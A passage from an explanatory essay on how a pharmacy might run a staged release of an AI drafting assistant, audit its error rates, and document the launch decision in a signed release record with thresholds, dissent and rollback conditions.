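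The pharmacy can then use a staged release to check the result in real work. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed described phased launches as an underused opportunity for research, because companies often cannot give a product to everyone at once. The pharmacy chooses ten pharmacists at random, and they send about 450 replies a day with the assistant. The pharmacists who do not have it yet serve as a comparison group.

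Two auditors read the replies without seeing the drafts. If the true rate of undetected errors is 0.36%, they should find about 18 in 5,000 replies, which would put the upper end of the interval at 0.57%. Collecting that many replies takes 11 working days. An audit of 500 replies would be too small to confirm that the rate is below the limit, but it could show by the second day that the rate is far above it. The auditors will miss some errors too, so the pharmacy should also test them with planted errors.

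The objection still holds for some products. If a supplier changes the model every week without notice, no user study will describe the version in use. In that case, the pharmacy could restrict the assistant to questions about parcels and refunds, where an uncorrected mistake does little damage.

### The release record

The pharmacy documents the decision in a short release record. It fills in and signs the claim and thresholds before the study so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

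| Field | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model snapshot, instructions to the model, review screen and training guide, each with a version number |
| Claim | When trained pharmacists review about 45 messages a day, at most 0.6% of drafts go out with an uncorrected serious error |
| Evidence | Benchmark of 5,000 drafts, and a study of 70 pharmacists with drafts and 35 without |
| Thresholds | Upper limit for undetected serious errors no higher than 0.6%, and for false alarms no higher than 10% |
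| Result | Undetected serious errors 0.36% (upper limit 0.56%), false alarms 3.0% (upper limit 5.4%), both passed |
| Known limits | Pharmacists caught only 49 of the 70 drafts that failed to recommend urgent care, and the study included no night shifts |
| Dissent | The lead pharmacist objected to using the assistant for messages that mention symptoms |
| Decision-maker | The chief pharmacist, who approved the release without those messages, with her reasons, signature and date |
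| Conditions for rollback | Seven or more serious errors in the first 500 audited replies, or any serious injury linked to a draft |

The version field covers the review screen and the training guide as well as the model. *A Secure User Interface* is a good example of the detail required. It names the exact model version and numbers the instructions to the model so that others can reproduce a result.

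The dissent field makes objections part of the release decision even when the product has met every criterion. Unlike the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, the lead pharmacist can point to a measured weakness, because users caught only 49 of 70 errors of one kind. The true detection rate for that kind of error could be as low as 58%, which is not visible in the overall rate of 87.9%. The chief pharmacist can disagree with the objection, but she has to record her reasons.

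The rollback condition works like a release criterion for a product that is already in use. The auditors would find seven or more undetected errors in 500 replies only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, but about 87% of the time if it were 2%. The record should also name the person who can switch the assistant off and the version to restore, so that the team doesn't lose time deciding this during an emergency.

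A system card covers a whole model, often across dozens of tests, while the release record explains one decision about one use. Cards can also leave out details needed to interpret a user study. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards often do not make clear what participants did: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Companies sometimes withhold such details for security or commercial reasons. The interviewees suggested giving different readers different levels of detail, so the pharmacy could publish a summary and show the planted errors only to an auditor.

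DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, is closer to the evidence part of the record. It applies to early studies in which clinicians use AI decision support with real patients. It lists what investigators should report, including the system's version, the users and their training, how often users departed from the advice, any errors or harm, and any changes to the system during the study. The pharmacy could use these items as a checklist for its staged release. But the guideline covers study reporting, not launch decisions, so it does not require a pass mark, a named decision-maker or a rollback condition. Where the law requires its own documents, as for some medical devices and high-risk systems, the release record can refer to them but not replace them.
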